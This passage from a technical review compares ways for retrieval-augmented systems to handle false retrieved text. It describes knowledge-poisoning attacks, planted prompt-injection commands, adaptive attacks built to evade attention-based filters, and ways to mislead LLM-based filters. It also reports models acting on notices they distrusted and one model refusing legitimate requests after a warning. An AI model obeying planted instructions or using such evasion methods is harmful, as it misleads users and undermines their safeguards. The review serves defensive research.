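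| Prompt | Clean context | Corrupted context | Misconception as the only context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 84.9% | 63.0% | 15.0% |
| Decomposition | 67.2% | 78.1% | 62.0% |

Decomposition beat the override instruction by 4.6 points on corrupted text. Most of that gain came from swapped entities (88.0% against 79.3%) and logical contradictions (83.2% against 75.4%), where a single statement is wrong and step 4 can find it. Decomposition was not clearly better than ordinary RAG on shifted dates and distracting evidence. Removing step 3 or step 4 lowered the average to about 66%. A prompt with five pointless steps, such as restating the question, scored 40.1%, though formatting failures may explain some of the drop.

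The price is a loss of 17.7 points on clean text. If $p$ is the share of contexts that contain a planted error, decomposition gives more right answers only when

$$78.1p + 67.2(1-p) > 63.0p + 84.9(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.54. Few document collections are that bad, so using this prompt for every question would usually lower accuracy. A likely cause of the loss is step 2. Without any context, Gemini answered only 44.7% of these questions correctly, so it would often have set a wrong answer from memory against a correct passage.

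The exact break-even point is hard to trust, because the model did 11 points better on corrupted text than on clean text, which is strange. Chen and colleagues suggest that the corruptions often left other evidence intact and that the automatic scoring may have credited hedged answers, but neither explains why clean text would be harder.

Using decomposition only where there is a conflict should reduce the damage. Chen and colleagues tried this by using a prompt to rate, from 0 to 1, how clearly the context contradicted the model's own answer. Only cases above 0.7 went through the five steps. On the corrupted records, this gate selected 30% of cases and accuracy reached 68.5%, while selecting 30% at random would have given about 67.5%. The gate used about 1.6 times as much computation as ordinary RAG, instead of 3 times, but random selection would have saved just as much.

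Decomposition helped three Claude models less, with gains of 2.2 to 4.6 points on corrupted text. Decomposition also leaves a written record of how the model resolved the conflict. This record seems useful for auditing, but it may not explain the answer. When the researchers inserted a statement that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context completely, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The Claude models' accuracy barely changed, so something other than the written steps may have determined their answers.

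The TruthfulQA result looks like the best argument for the method, but it lacks a baseline in which the model answers without any context. In Yigit-Sert's test, GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 TruthfulQA questions correctly from memory. That test used a different model and different grading, so the comparison is rough, but discarding the misleading passage might have worked as well as reasoning about it.

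Step 4 has the same weakness with recent news as the override instruction. It would be safer to word the step so that the model checks whether the statement could have become true since its training data ended, but Chen and colleagues did not test such a wording.

### Marking doubtful text

A filter can also label a doubtful sentence and leave it in place. This works only if the model can disregard a labeled sentence, and models do that imperfectly.

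Cheng and colleagues tested labels on the same kind of wrong draft solutions as in their filtering experiment. In the prompt, they repeatedly labelled the draft incorrect, in capital letters, and instructed the model not to copy its final answer. The table gives averages for six open-weight models, calculated from their results. The Game of 24 is a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

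| Test | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check it | Wrong draft, labelled incorrect | Wrong draft, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54.8% | 33.1% | 47.4% | 54.4% |
| Contest mathematics (2025) | 59.2% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 57.5% |
| Game of 24 | 77.6% | 46.3% | 65.0% | 77.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 63.7% | 31.6% | 69.3% | 55.4% |

Labels raised the average in every test, but in the first three, filtering raised it further and almost restored the accuracy that models had without a draft. This happened even though the labels came from the answer key and were always right, while the filtering model had to judge the draft itself. Cheng and colleagues also compared the structure of solutions in the Game of 24 and found that models that saw a labelled draft still produced solutions closer to it than models that saw no draft. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did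 worse with the label in mathematics, scoring 48.5% on the 2025 contest when told to check the draft and 40.0% when told that the draft was wrong.

General knowledge is the exception, and it may be the most relevant test because truth filters mostly deal with facts. Five of the six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. The questions are multiple choice, so a reliable label rules out one option, but this can't fully explain the gain because GPQA is also multiple choice and showed no such gain. In practice, a filter's labels are sometimes wrong, and users rarely supply a list of possible answers.

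Models can also act on text they have rated as untrustworthy. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave five models false notices, such as payment demands and schedule changes, along with simulated tools to act on them. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7 and then received a user's request to act on it. After rating a notice 3 or lower, models still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

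The researchers then added a general warning about misinformation before the notice. To measure the warning's drawbacks, they paired each false notice with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation.

| Model | Harmful actions, no warning | Harmful actions, warning | Legitimate actions, no warning | Legitimate actions, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
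| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3 14B. But Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the lowest rate of harmful actions, also stopped carrying out nearly half of the legitimate requests it had handled before. A general warning doesn't identify the false statement, so a cautious model may treat everything as suspect. Giving each model its own earlier rating is closer to labeling a particular passage. It lowered harmful actions by an average of 16 points, about as much as the warning did.

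The user's request mattered more than the notice's credibility. When Kanaan and colleagues added obvious signs of a scam, ratings fell by almost a point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. When the user forwarded the notice without directly asking for the action, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level. A question to a RAG system may have a similar effect if the doubtful sentence is the only one that answers it. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured actions instead of answers, and models could not check many of the scheduling claims.

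These results favour removal when the verdict is reliable and the false statement has no further use, since the model can't repeat a sentence it never received. Marking the statement as false is much better when the verdict is wrong, because the model still has the sentence and can overrule the label. Marking also preserves the wording that a citation refers to, keeps a rebuttal next to the claim it rebuts, and lets the model tell the user that sources disagree.

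The label's wording probably matters too. If an outdated filter marks the report of the Riemann proof as "false", it may lead the reader to make the same mistake. If the label is instead "Unconfirmed: describes an event after this checker's knowledge cutoff", the reader could search for confirmation or answer that a recent report describes a proof.

### Lowering a passage's weight inside the model

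A developer who runs an open-weight model can reduce a passage's influence by lowering the attention weights on it, without relying on the model to follow a label. Attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the attention weights on passages with low credibility scores.

If passage $i$ has score $s_i$ and $S$ is the set of scores for all the retrieved passages, each token in the passage gets the multiplier

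$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)}$$

Tokens outside the passages, such as those in the question, get a multiplier of 1. CrAM multiplies the attention weights by these multipliers and rescales them so they add up to 1 again.

The formula only compares passages with one another. Scores of 8, 9 and 10 out of 10 give multipliers of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the lowest-scoring of three credible passages gets no attention in the modified heads. If every passage has the same score, the formula divides by zero, so a working system needs a separate rule for that case.

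A multiplier of 0 doesn't remove a passage completely, because CrAM modifies only some of the model's attention heads. To choose them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each with one false passage among the good ones, and measured the probability that the model would give the false answer. They then blocked one head's attention to the false passage, measured the probability again, and selected the heads for which blocking lowered it most on average. With perfect credibility scores, Llama 3 8B answered 64.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly when CrAM modified the selected heads, but only 51.5% when it modified all of them.

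The same study compares labelling, deletion and lower weights directly. Each model received four passages from Wikipedia and one false passage that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-3.5 also scored the credibility of every passage, so the scores contained mistakes. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Model | Good passages only | False passage added | Reader told the scores | Low-scoring passages deleted | CrAM |
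|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 55.3% | 25.0% | 29.7% | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 20.5% | 54.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 49.5% | 57.7% | 62.2% |

Deletion beat giving the reader model the scores by 8 to 34 points, which is further evidence against relying on labels, at least with small models. CrAM beat deletion by another 2 to 5 points. The methods ranked in the same order on Natural Questions.

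CrAM may do better than deletion because GPT-3.5 scored some good passages too low, and CrAM leaves those passages some influence while deletion removes them. Its lead may also come partly from how the test's false passages were written. They sometimes named the right answer in order to deny it, as in a claim that the first physics laureate was Einstein and not Röntgen. Deng and colleagues think this is why CrAM, when given perfect credibility scores, sometimes did better with the false passage than ordinary RAG did with the good passages alone. Deleting the passage also removes this hint, which honest mistakes on web pages seldom contain.

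CrAM depends on the credibility scores as much as a filter depends on its verdicts. If the only page reporting the Riemann proof gets the lowest score, the effect may be close to deleting the page. The method also works on whole passages, so it can't separate that report from the false prize figure on the same page.

### Training the reader to judge and answer

A model can be trained to judge the retrieved text as part of answering. Wang and colleagues, who also tested a filter that drops whole segments, developed RW-Steering for this. Each training example contains a question, a context with good and bad segments, and a target text with a judgement of every segment followed by the answer. The model learns to write the judgements and the answer as one continuous text. The researchers added examples with no more than three bad segments because they believe a few overlooked ones do disproportionate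 harm.

With Qwen2 1.5B, the trained reader's response quality stayed between 74 and 79 out of 100 as the number of bad segments rose from none to 19 out of 20, while the filter's score fell as low as 54.5. But the filter used a model without this training, so the gap doesn't show that leaving the text in is better. A filter trained on the same examples might have closed much of the gap.

RW-Steering's advantage also depended on the amount of bad text varying. When every fake-news question came with three good segments and two bad ones, ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers was slightly more accurate than RW-Steering in all four models. Those fine-tuned models did worse when the proportion changed, sometimes worse than before training. Training a model to recognise bad segments as a separate task from answering also added little, because the model often identified a bad segment and still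 used it in its answer.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model to fall back on memory. For each question, the model generates some answers with the retrieved context and some without it, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If an answer from memory is correct, training also makes the model more likely to give it when the context is present.

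Most retrieved context is useful, so this process would normally teach the model to favour the context. To counter that, the method reduces the penalty for answers from memory that turn out to be worse than average. If $\hat{A}$ measures how much better or worse than average such an answer was, training uses

$$T(\hat{A}) = \begin{cases} \hat{A} & \text{if } \hat{A} > 0 \\ \beta\hat{A} & \text{if } \hat{A} \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

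The system adjusts $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1 during training. On the main dataset, $\beta$ settled at 0.01 within eight steps, so this part of the training barely penalized the model for a wrong answer from memory.

The table averages the results for Qwen2.5 7B over three sets of questions with correct context and three with wrong context.

| Method | Correct context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|
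| No context, no training | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Context, no training | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| Context, ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 24.2% |
| Context, Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% |

Knowledgeable-R1 scored about 13 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning when the context was wrong and about 1 point lower when it was correct. Discarding the wrong context would also have helped (first row). On the simplest of the three sets, the untrained model scored 32.3% with no context, compared with 29.4% for Knowledgeable-R1 with wrong context.

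For news, the most important case is when the model's memory is wrong and the context is right. On two groups of such questions, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 69% and 73% correctly, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 72% on both. That is a smaller loss in accuracy than the light penalty might suggest. But the wrong contexts in this dataset are deliberately counterfactual, and the model may have learned to recognise how such text is written, as may the trained classifiers. These questions also don't test whether the model would accept a surprising report about an event after its cutoff.

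Cheng and colleagues tried a stricter form of training, which teaches a model to start again when it finds an error in a draft. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 correct drafts and 40,000 wrong ones. For a wrong draft, the target was a check that found the error, followed by a solution the model had written without seeing the draft. For a correct draft, the target was a check that approved it, followed by the draft's answer.

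This fallback training raised accuracy after a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on one mathematics contest, but by only 2 to 7 points on three others. All four scores remained below the model's scores with no draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts, although half of its training examples taught it to reuse them. The same side effect would be harmful in a RAG system where most passages are right.

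Kanaan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained two models to refuse false notices. Harmful actions on real scams and false claims fell from 78% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 87% to 16% for Gemma 2 9B. Llama still completed 97% of legitimate requests, but Gemma's rate fell from 98% to 84%. When the models didn't have to rate the message first, harmful actions rose to 71% for Llama and 44% for Gemma. A developer who trains a reader this way should probably keep the instruction to rate the message in the prompt.

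### Choosing for the subject and the model

For stable facts that are easy to check, such as who founded a company, the override instruction is a sensible first choice because it takes little effort to add and keeps the whole passage. Deletion is worth adding if the reader still repeats errors and the filter can provide evidence against the sentences it removes. With an open-weight reader, a developer can also compare CrAM with deletion, using the same credibility scores for both.

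On fast-changing subjects, it is safer to keep the text and label it with its date and the reason for doubt. An override instruction for these subjects should state that the model can't use its memory to refute reports of events after its training cutoff. Decomposition and Knowledgeable-R1 both give the model's memory more influence, which is risky when that memory is likely to be out of date.

Disputed questions need to be handled differently because they have no single accepted answer. If two medical bodies disagree about a treatment, deleting one recommendation creates a false impression of agreement, and labelling it "false" does much the same. The labels should give the source and date of each position, and the prompt should tell the model to report the disagreement. The experiments above offer little guidance on this, since nearly all of them scored responses against one accepted answer.

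If the reader is a closed model, the developer can change only the prompt and the retrieved text, which rules out using CrAM or the training methods on the reader itself. A smaller open-weight model can still check the passages first, and the developer can train it for that job. But the closed model may contain more knowledge than the smaller one, so the smaller model should label doubtful statements by default and delete them only when it can cite evidence.

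## When someone plants the false text on purpose

In poisoning, an attacker plants false text in a document collection so that a RAG system will retrieve it and give the attacker's chosen answer. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, the attacker can design the text to get past a filter. The attacker may need only a wiki account, a web page or permission to upload files. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of planted text that makes a system name syphilis instead of AIDS as the disease that HIV causes.

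A planted passage has to match the question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and then it has to change the language model's answer. An attacker who knows about the filter can also write the passage to get past it. Deliberate planting weakens several of the usual checks. Comparing passages works when their errors are independent, but an attacker can plant several pages that agree. Relevance filtering gives little protection, because the attacker writes the passage to be relevant. Checking against the model's memory can still catch a false claim about a well-known fact, but the attacker can choose a subject that the model's memory barely covers.

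Researchers measure an attack by its success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. The next three defences try to lower this rate by looking for signs that someone built a passage to force a particular answer, rather than by judging whether the passage is true.

### Provisional answers from a small model

Edemacu and colleagues' method, FilterRAG, exploits a habit of attackers, who tend to pack a passage with words from the question and from the false answer. The filter knows the question but not the attacker's answer, so a small language model supplies a guess. FilterRAG handles each retrieved passage separately:

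1. The small model reads the question and the passage, and writes a provisional answer.
2. Code counts the words in the passage that are close in meaning to a word in the question or the provisional answer, including repeats.
3. It divides this count by the number of different words in the passage.
4. If the result is 0.2 or more, it deletes the passage.

The sentence "The human immunodeficiency virus causes syphilis" scores close to 1 as an answer to the question about HIV because nearly every word matches. A long encyclopedia entry on the virus would score much lower because it contains many other words. But changing "syphilis" to "AIDS" makes the sentence true and leaves the score the same, since the provisional answer changes too. FilterRAG detects a style of writing that short, direct, true statements can share.

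A second version, ML-FilterRAG, gives this score to a trained classifier along with three others, such as how predictable the passage is to a language model. It needs labelled examples of poisoned text for training. These are the results for FilterRAG with GPT-4 as the reader:

| Dataset | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, FilterRAG | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, FilterRAG | Accuracy, no poison or filter |
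|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.0% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| MS-MARCO | 82.4% | 9.0% | 17.3% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Natural Questions | 87.0% | 3.0% | 11.9% | 81.8% | 83.3% |

Even with no poisoned text, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer to between 2% and 9% of the questions, which accounts for most of the remaining attack success. ML-FilterRAG's accuracy was within 2.3 points of the unpoisoned system's on all three datasets. Results were worse with Llama 3 as the reader. On HotpotQA, its accuracy was 66.5% without poison and 53.6% after FilterRAG cleaned the poisoned results.

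The test favoured the filter. Edemacu and colleagues retrieved two poisoned and two clean passages for each question and passed only two on to the reader. Without a filter, the reader received almost only poisoned passages, while a perfect filter would leave it with the two clean ones. They never ran the filter on results without poison, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy it loses on clean questions. They also don't report how many clean passages the filter deleted, although they blame such deletions for the lost accuracy.

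On MS-MARCO, lowering the filter's threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 cut attack success from 9% to 5%, but accuracy fell from 84.0% to 62.4% because the filter deleted more clean text. Raising the threshold to 0.3 increased attack success to 20%. A developer whose passages are much shorter or longer than those tested would have to find a new threshold.

Edemacu and colleagues tested only one family of attacks, PoisonedRAG, and no attacks that adapted to the filter. Matching words by meaning makes the filter harder to evade with synonyms, but an attacker who knows about the score can try to write in a style that doesn't trigger the filter.

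### Passages that draw unusual attention

If one false passage among ten changes the answer, it must have more influence than the other nine. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, estimate that influence from attention weights, the same quantities that CrAM adjusts. Their Attention-Variance Filter needs an answer to work backwards from, so the model first answers with all the passages in place. Code then adds up the attention that the words of the answer pay to each passage. If $S_i$ is the total for passage $i$, its share in percent is

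$$a_i = 100 \times \frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j}$$

When ten passages have equal influence, each share is 10 and the variance of the shares is 0. If one passage has a share of 28 and the other nine have 8 each, the variance is

$$\frac{(28-10)^2 + 9 \times (8-10)^2}{10} = 36$$

The filter's threshold is 26.2, so it removes the passage with the largest share. It can then recompute the shares and remove another, up to a fixed limit. In the main tests, the limit was one passage in ten, the same number the researchers had planted.

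This requires the model's attention weights. GPT-4o doesn't expose them, so Choudhary and colleagues used attention weights from a small open model, Mistral 7B, on the same passages. The table shows GPT-4o's results against planted false passages for 100 questions from each dataset. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about the news.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no filter | Clean accuracy, filter | Poisoned accuracy, no filter | Poisoned accuracy, filter | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter |
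|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 66.2% | 59.6% | 43.6% | 50.8% | 25.0% | 6.8% |
| RealtimeQA | 69.8% | 63.0% | 55.6% | 61.4% | 26.6% | 9.2% |
| Natural Questions | 61.2% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 58.8% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

The filter prevented most of the successful attacks, but it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on clean passages by 5 to 7 points, about as much as it raised accuracy on poisoned ones. By these figures, it would raise overall accuracy only if attackers had poisoned the results for at least 48% to 69% of questions, depending on the dataset. Accuracy understates the benefit, however, because an answer that an attacker chose may do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

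Accuracy falls because the filter sometimes removes good passages. In tests with Mistral 7B and Llama 2, it removed a passage from 24% of the result sets that contained no poison, with rates from 9% to 36% depending on the model and dataset. Choudhary and colleagues accept this because losing one good passage out of ten rarely changes the answer. They assume that at least two good passages support the right answer and acknowledge that the filter may remove the right answer if very few passages contain it.

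A cruder method, deleting the passage that a relevance-ranking model scored highest, stopped this attack nearly as well. Attack success with GPT-4o was 6.0%, 10.6% and 1.0% on the three datasets. This shows how closely poisoned passages match the question, but when there is no attack, the method would usually delete the passage the reader needs most. Warning the model that some passages might mislead it barely helped, lowering attack success on the multiple-choice questions from 25.0% to 23.6%.

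Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter, using automated search to find false passages that changed the answer without drawing unusual attention. These attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. The researchers tested only 20 questions per dataset and favoured ones where ordinary attacks had already worked, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Each passage took between about two and five hours to optimise, and the attacker needed access to the model and the other retrieved passages, which would deter a casual attacker more than a well-funded one.

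### Removing one passage at a time

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, combine two layers of defence. In the first, they train the retriever to rank correct passages above false rewrites of them. The rewrites contain invented facts, contradictions or misleading reasoning. The second layer is a filter that measures influence directly, by removing each passage in turn and checking how the answer changes. With five passages, the model answers once with all of them and once without each, so it generates six answers before the final one. Each passage then gets a score:

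$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + 0.5 \times \max(0, \Delta H_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity between the answer with all the passages and the answer without passage $i$. $\Delta H_i$ is how much less uncertain the model becomes without passage $i$. The filter removes the passage with the highest score.

The uncertainty term is supposed to separate poison from useful evidence, since removing a confusing falsehood should make the model more certain. But this term can only raise a score. If a good passage is the sole source of the answer, removing it changes the answer completely, so the passage gets a high score that nothing in the formula offsets. Kumar and colleagues list this among the known failures. They haven't yet reported how much each term contributes.

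When 10% of a document collection built from Natural Questions was poisoned, attacks on a retriever without this training succeeded on seven of the 69 questions (10.1%) for which the search returned a poisoned passage. The trained retriever lowered this to five (7.2%), and the filter lowered it to zero with either retriever. Because the sample is so small, the true success rate of attacks against the filter could still be as high as about 4%. At 30% poisoning, the filter stopped all 190 attacks.

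Kumar and colleagues measured the filter's damage by how often the correct passage stayed in the top five. At 30% poisoning, the trained retriever put it there for 318 of 1,000 questions, and filtering reduced that to 274, a loss of about one in seven. At 10% poisoning, the filter removed the correct passage for only five questions, and with the untrained retriever it removed no correct passages at either level. They didn't report answer accuracy or run the filter on unpoisoned results, so the study doesn't show how much the filter harms answers when no text is poisoned.

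It doesn't test an adaptive attacker either. Kumar and colleagues describe the main weakness. If several planted passages make the same false claim, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so none of them gets a high score. They have written a version that removes passages repeatedly but give no results for it.

### Why news can look like an attack

These defences don't reject a passage for contradicting what a model learned in training, so they avoid one fault of the outdated filter in the Riemann example. But they can make the same mistake for another reason. Suppose that nine of ten retrieved pages call the Riemann hypothesis unsolved and one reports the proof. If the reader answers that the hypothesis has been proved, its answer depends on that one page. The page probably draws far more attention than the others, and removing it would reverse the answer, so both influence-based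 filters could delete it.

A high score is therefore a better reason to look for a second source than to delete the passage. Other outlets will usually report a real event within days. A planted claim may have no independent support, although an attacker who controls several sites can fake that support.

### Filters that strip planted instructions

An attacker can also plant a command to the model, such as an instruction to ignore the user's question and give a certain answer. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Removing such commands is a narrower task than removing falsehoods, and filters can do it much more reliably.

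Judging these filters takes two measures. The first is how often the language model still follows the planted text, which some studies call compliance and others attack success. The second is how much clean text the filter keeps. As with truth filters, a filter can easily do well on one measure but not the other.

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) reports both for three filters. The researchers studied models that produce training data by writing questions about a document and then answering them. This is a different job from answering a user, but the model that writes the answers also reads untrusted text, as a RAG reader does. The researchers inserted 17 types of instruction into passages from three document collections and tested six open models. Retention is the percentage of clean characters that remain after filtering.

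| Filter | Compliance | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | – |
| Keywords and text patterns | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| Trained classifier | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| Language model told to find and remove instructions | 66.3% | 98.4% |

The simplest filter did best on both measures. It splits the text into sentences and paragraphs and drops any that contain typical override phrases or policy-like wording. Its lead probably depends on the wording of the test instructions, because a fixed list misses phrasings its author didn't foresee. The filter might also delete harmless passages from a collection that discusses prompt injection. Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that the trained classifier removed clean text because it misclassified technical writing as instructions.

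Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. When the planted text contained an instruction not to summarise and the user had asked for a summary, the smallest Qwen3 model followed the planted instruction 26% of the time, while the 32-billion-parameter model followed it 95% of the time.

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that tells a small model to follow whatever instructions the document contains. The model generates a single token, and code checks which words in the document received the most attention. If a run of neighbouring words stands out strongly enough, the code deletes it. The process repeats up to five times in case there are several instructions. Instructions that models readily follow also tend to draw attention, so making an attack more effective tends to make it easier to detect.

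With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, a standard injection attack on HotpotQA succeeded 66% of the time without PISanitizer and 1% with it. Under attack, PISanitizer raised the reader's score for word overlap with the reference answers from 0.24 to 0.59, the same as with no attack. Stronger readers also benefited. On a code-completion task, GPT-5 followed the planted text 68% of the time without PISanitizer and never with it. Six attacks designed to evade PISanitizer succeeded at most 4% of the time.

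The filter removed less than one token on average from documents with no planted text. When there was planted text, about a fifth of what the filter removed was clean. Geng and colleagues also measured how well the reader could still do its task. This can be more informative than measuring how much clean text is kept, because losing a few words may remove the answer. With no attack present, DataFilter, a model trained to strip out instructions, lowered the reader's score from 100% to 33% on a task that required matching a summary to the right paragraph.

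An instruction is easier to spot than a false fact because most documents are written to inform people and don't contain instructions for an AI model. A filter can therefore recognise an instruction by its form, or by whether a model reacts to it, without checking facts about the topic. The false sentence about a $10 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis has the same form as the correct one about $1 million. PISanitizer would leave both in the text, and Geng and colleagues state that it can't stop a planted falsehood that contains no instruction.

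The advantage disappears when documents contain legitimate instructions. In AgentDojo, a test in which AI agents carry out tasks such as paying bills, PISanitizer lowered the share of tasks completed from 82% to 71% when there was no attack. Geng and colleagues examined 13 cases in which it had affected the result, and in 11 of them it had deleted an instruction that the task required, such as a request to send payment to a particular account. A filter can't determine from the wording of such a request whether the account belongs to a supplier or a thief.

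### Attacks on the filter

A filter that uses a language model also has to read the planted text, which may influence its verdicts. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned evidence and planted instructions can mislead models that check facts. It reports that research on this problem is growing but is still much scarcer than research on how models help attackers or defenders.

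An attacker might want the filter to let a false passage through. The language-model filter's weak result in Alimaskina and colleagues' test is consistent with this, and Geng and colleagues found much the same with their own version, which lowered attack success on HotpotQA only from 66% to 53%. Neither study establishes whether the planted instructions misled the filter or the filter failed to detect them.

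The attacker might instead want the filter to delete a true passage, such as a safety warning or a report of a rival's success. None of the experiments above tested this. The closest evidence is that Sun and colleagues found falsified evidence often reversed models' correct verdicts. If a filter searches the web before it judges a sentence, an attacker could try to plant false evidence for it to find. This would be harder to notice than an ordinary poisoning attack, because the false page would not have to reach the reader and the only visible effect would be a missing sentence.

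A developer can limit the harm a compromised filter does by letting it return only sentence numbers. Hostile text can still cause a wrong deletion, but it can't make the filter write a falsehood into the passage. PISanitizer goes further by discarding the one token its model writes and using only the attention weights. It also removes most planted commands, so it is a reasonable first step before a truth filter. The truth filter should have no tools beyond search, and it should log each deletion with the evidence for it. If many deletions rest on the same unfamiliar website, someone may be trying to manipulate the filter.

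## Testing a filter and choosing how strict to make it

A filter can judge most sentences correctly and still delete more true sentences than false ones, because most sentences in ordinary documents are true. Suppose 5 of 100 retrieved sentences are false, and the filter removes 80% of the false sentences and 10% of the true ones. On average, it deletes 4 false sentences and 9.5 true ones, so about 30% of its deletions are correct.

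In general, if a share $r$ of the sentences is false, and the filter deletes a share $d$ of the false sentences and $f$ of the true ones, the share of its deletions that are right is

$$\frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}$$

The result depends heavily on $r$, which differs widely between collections. *LLMpedia* (2026) compares two AI-written encyclopedias with Wikipedia and reports that 0.8% of LLMpedia's claims and 1.8% of Grokipedia's were false. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there, although the other statement may be the wrong one. The wording of a search can affect $r$ more than the choice of site. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) audits TikTok searches about breast cancer and reports possible misinformation in 6% to 7% of relevant results for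 clinical wording and 54% for alternative-medicine wording.

The last column below applies the illustrative filter to each figure, counting every contradictory or suspect item as false.

| Material | False, contradictory or suspect | Deletions that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| LLMpedia | 0.8% | 6% |
| Grokipedia | 1.8% | 13% |
| English Wikipedia | 3.3% | 21% |
| TikTok, clinical wording | 6–7% | 35–38% |
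| TikTok, alternative-medicine wording | 54% | 90% |

Unverifiable claims were much more common than false ones in the two encyclopedias. Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted 13.3% of LLMpedia's claims and 19.1% of Grokipedia's. A filter that deleted every claim it couldn't confirm would remove roughly 11 to 17 unverifiable claims for every false one.

An answer may also depend on several sentences. If it needs three true ones, and the filter has an independent 10% chance of removing each, the chance that all three survive is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. Real losses are seldom independent, since a filter with outdated information that rejects one sentence about a recent event will probably reject the next two as well. This clustering reduces the number of answers that lose a sentence, but the losses fall mostly on questions about recent events, which most need retrieval.

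### The break-even point for answers

Many deletions leave the answer unchanged, so sentence counts don't show whether a filter is worth using. For that, a developer has to measure answer accuracy on clean and corrupted contexts, with and without the filter. Suppose that filtering gains $g$ points on corrupted contexts and loses $l$ points on clean ones. If a share $c$ of all contexts is corrupted, the overall change in accuracy is

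$$cg - (1-c)l$$

which is positive only when

$$c > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

For context-driven decomposition, $g = 15.1$ and $l = 17.7$, which gives the break-even point of 54% mentioned earlier. A single average can hide this trade-off. When Chen and colleagues combined clean and corrupted accuracy into a harmonic mean, decomposition scored 72.2%, almost the same as ordinary RAG at 72.3%.

For the filtering prompt, the same study reports only the gain on corrupted contexts, 3.3 points. The formula then gives $gc/(1-c)$ as the largest loss on clean contexts that this gain can offset. If 5% of contexts are corrupted, that is 0.17 points, or fewer than 2 answers in 1,000.

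The share $c$ should include only contexts with an error that could change the answer, because test designers usually plant errors that are relevant to the question. It is a share of contexts, not of sentences. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of being false, a 20-sentence context contains at least one false sentence 18% of the time, but many of those errors have nothing to do with the question.

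### When a wrong answer costs more than an abstention

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a score that, unlike accuracy, separates abstentions from wrong answers. It gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is how confident the model should be before it answers. The penalty is 1 point when $t$ is 50% and 9 points when $t$ is 90%.

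An invented example shows how the penalty moves the break-even point. Each row describes 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, unfiltered | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Corrupted, filtered | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Clean, unfiltered | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Clean, filtered | 80 | 5 | 15 |

Measured by accuracy alone, the filter gains 10 points on corrupted contexts and loses 5 on clean ones, so it improves the overall score when more than 33% of contexts are corrupted. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the gain on corrupted contexts rises to 30 points because the filter also prevents 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. The loss on clean contexts is still 5, so the threshold falls to 14%. With a penalty of 9, it falls to 3%.

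This assumes that the reader model abstains when the filter deletes its evidence. If it answers those five clean questions wrongly instead, the break-even point is 25% with a penalty of 1 and 21% with a penalty of 9. High stakes therefore favour a strict filter mainly when the reader model can abstain when it lacks evidence.

Costs also determine how sure the filter should be before it deletes a sentence. Let $p$ be the probability that the sentence is false, $A$ the cost of deleting it if it is true, and $B$ the cost of keeping it if it is false. Deletion pays when $pB > (1-p)A$, or

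$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

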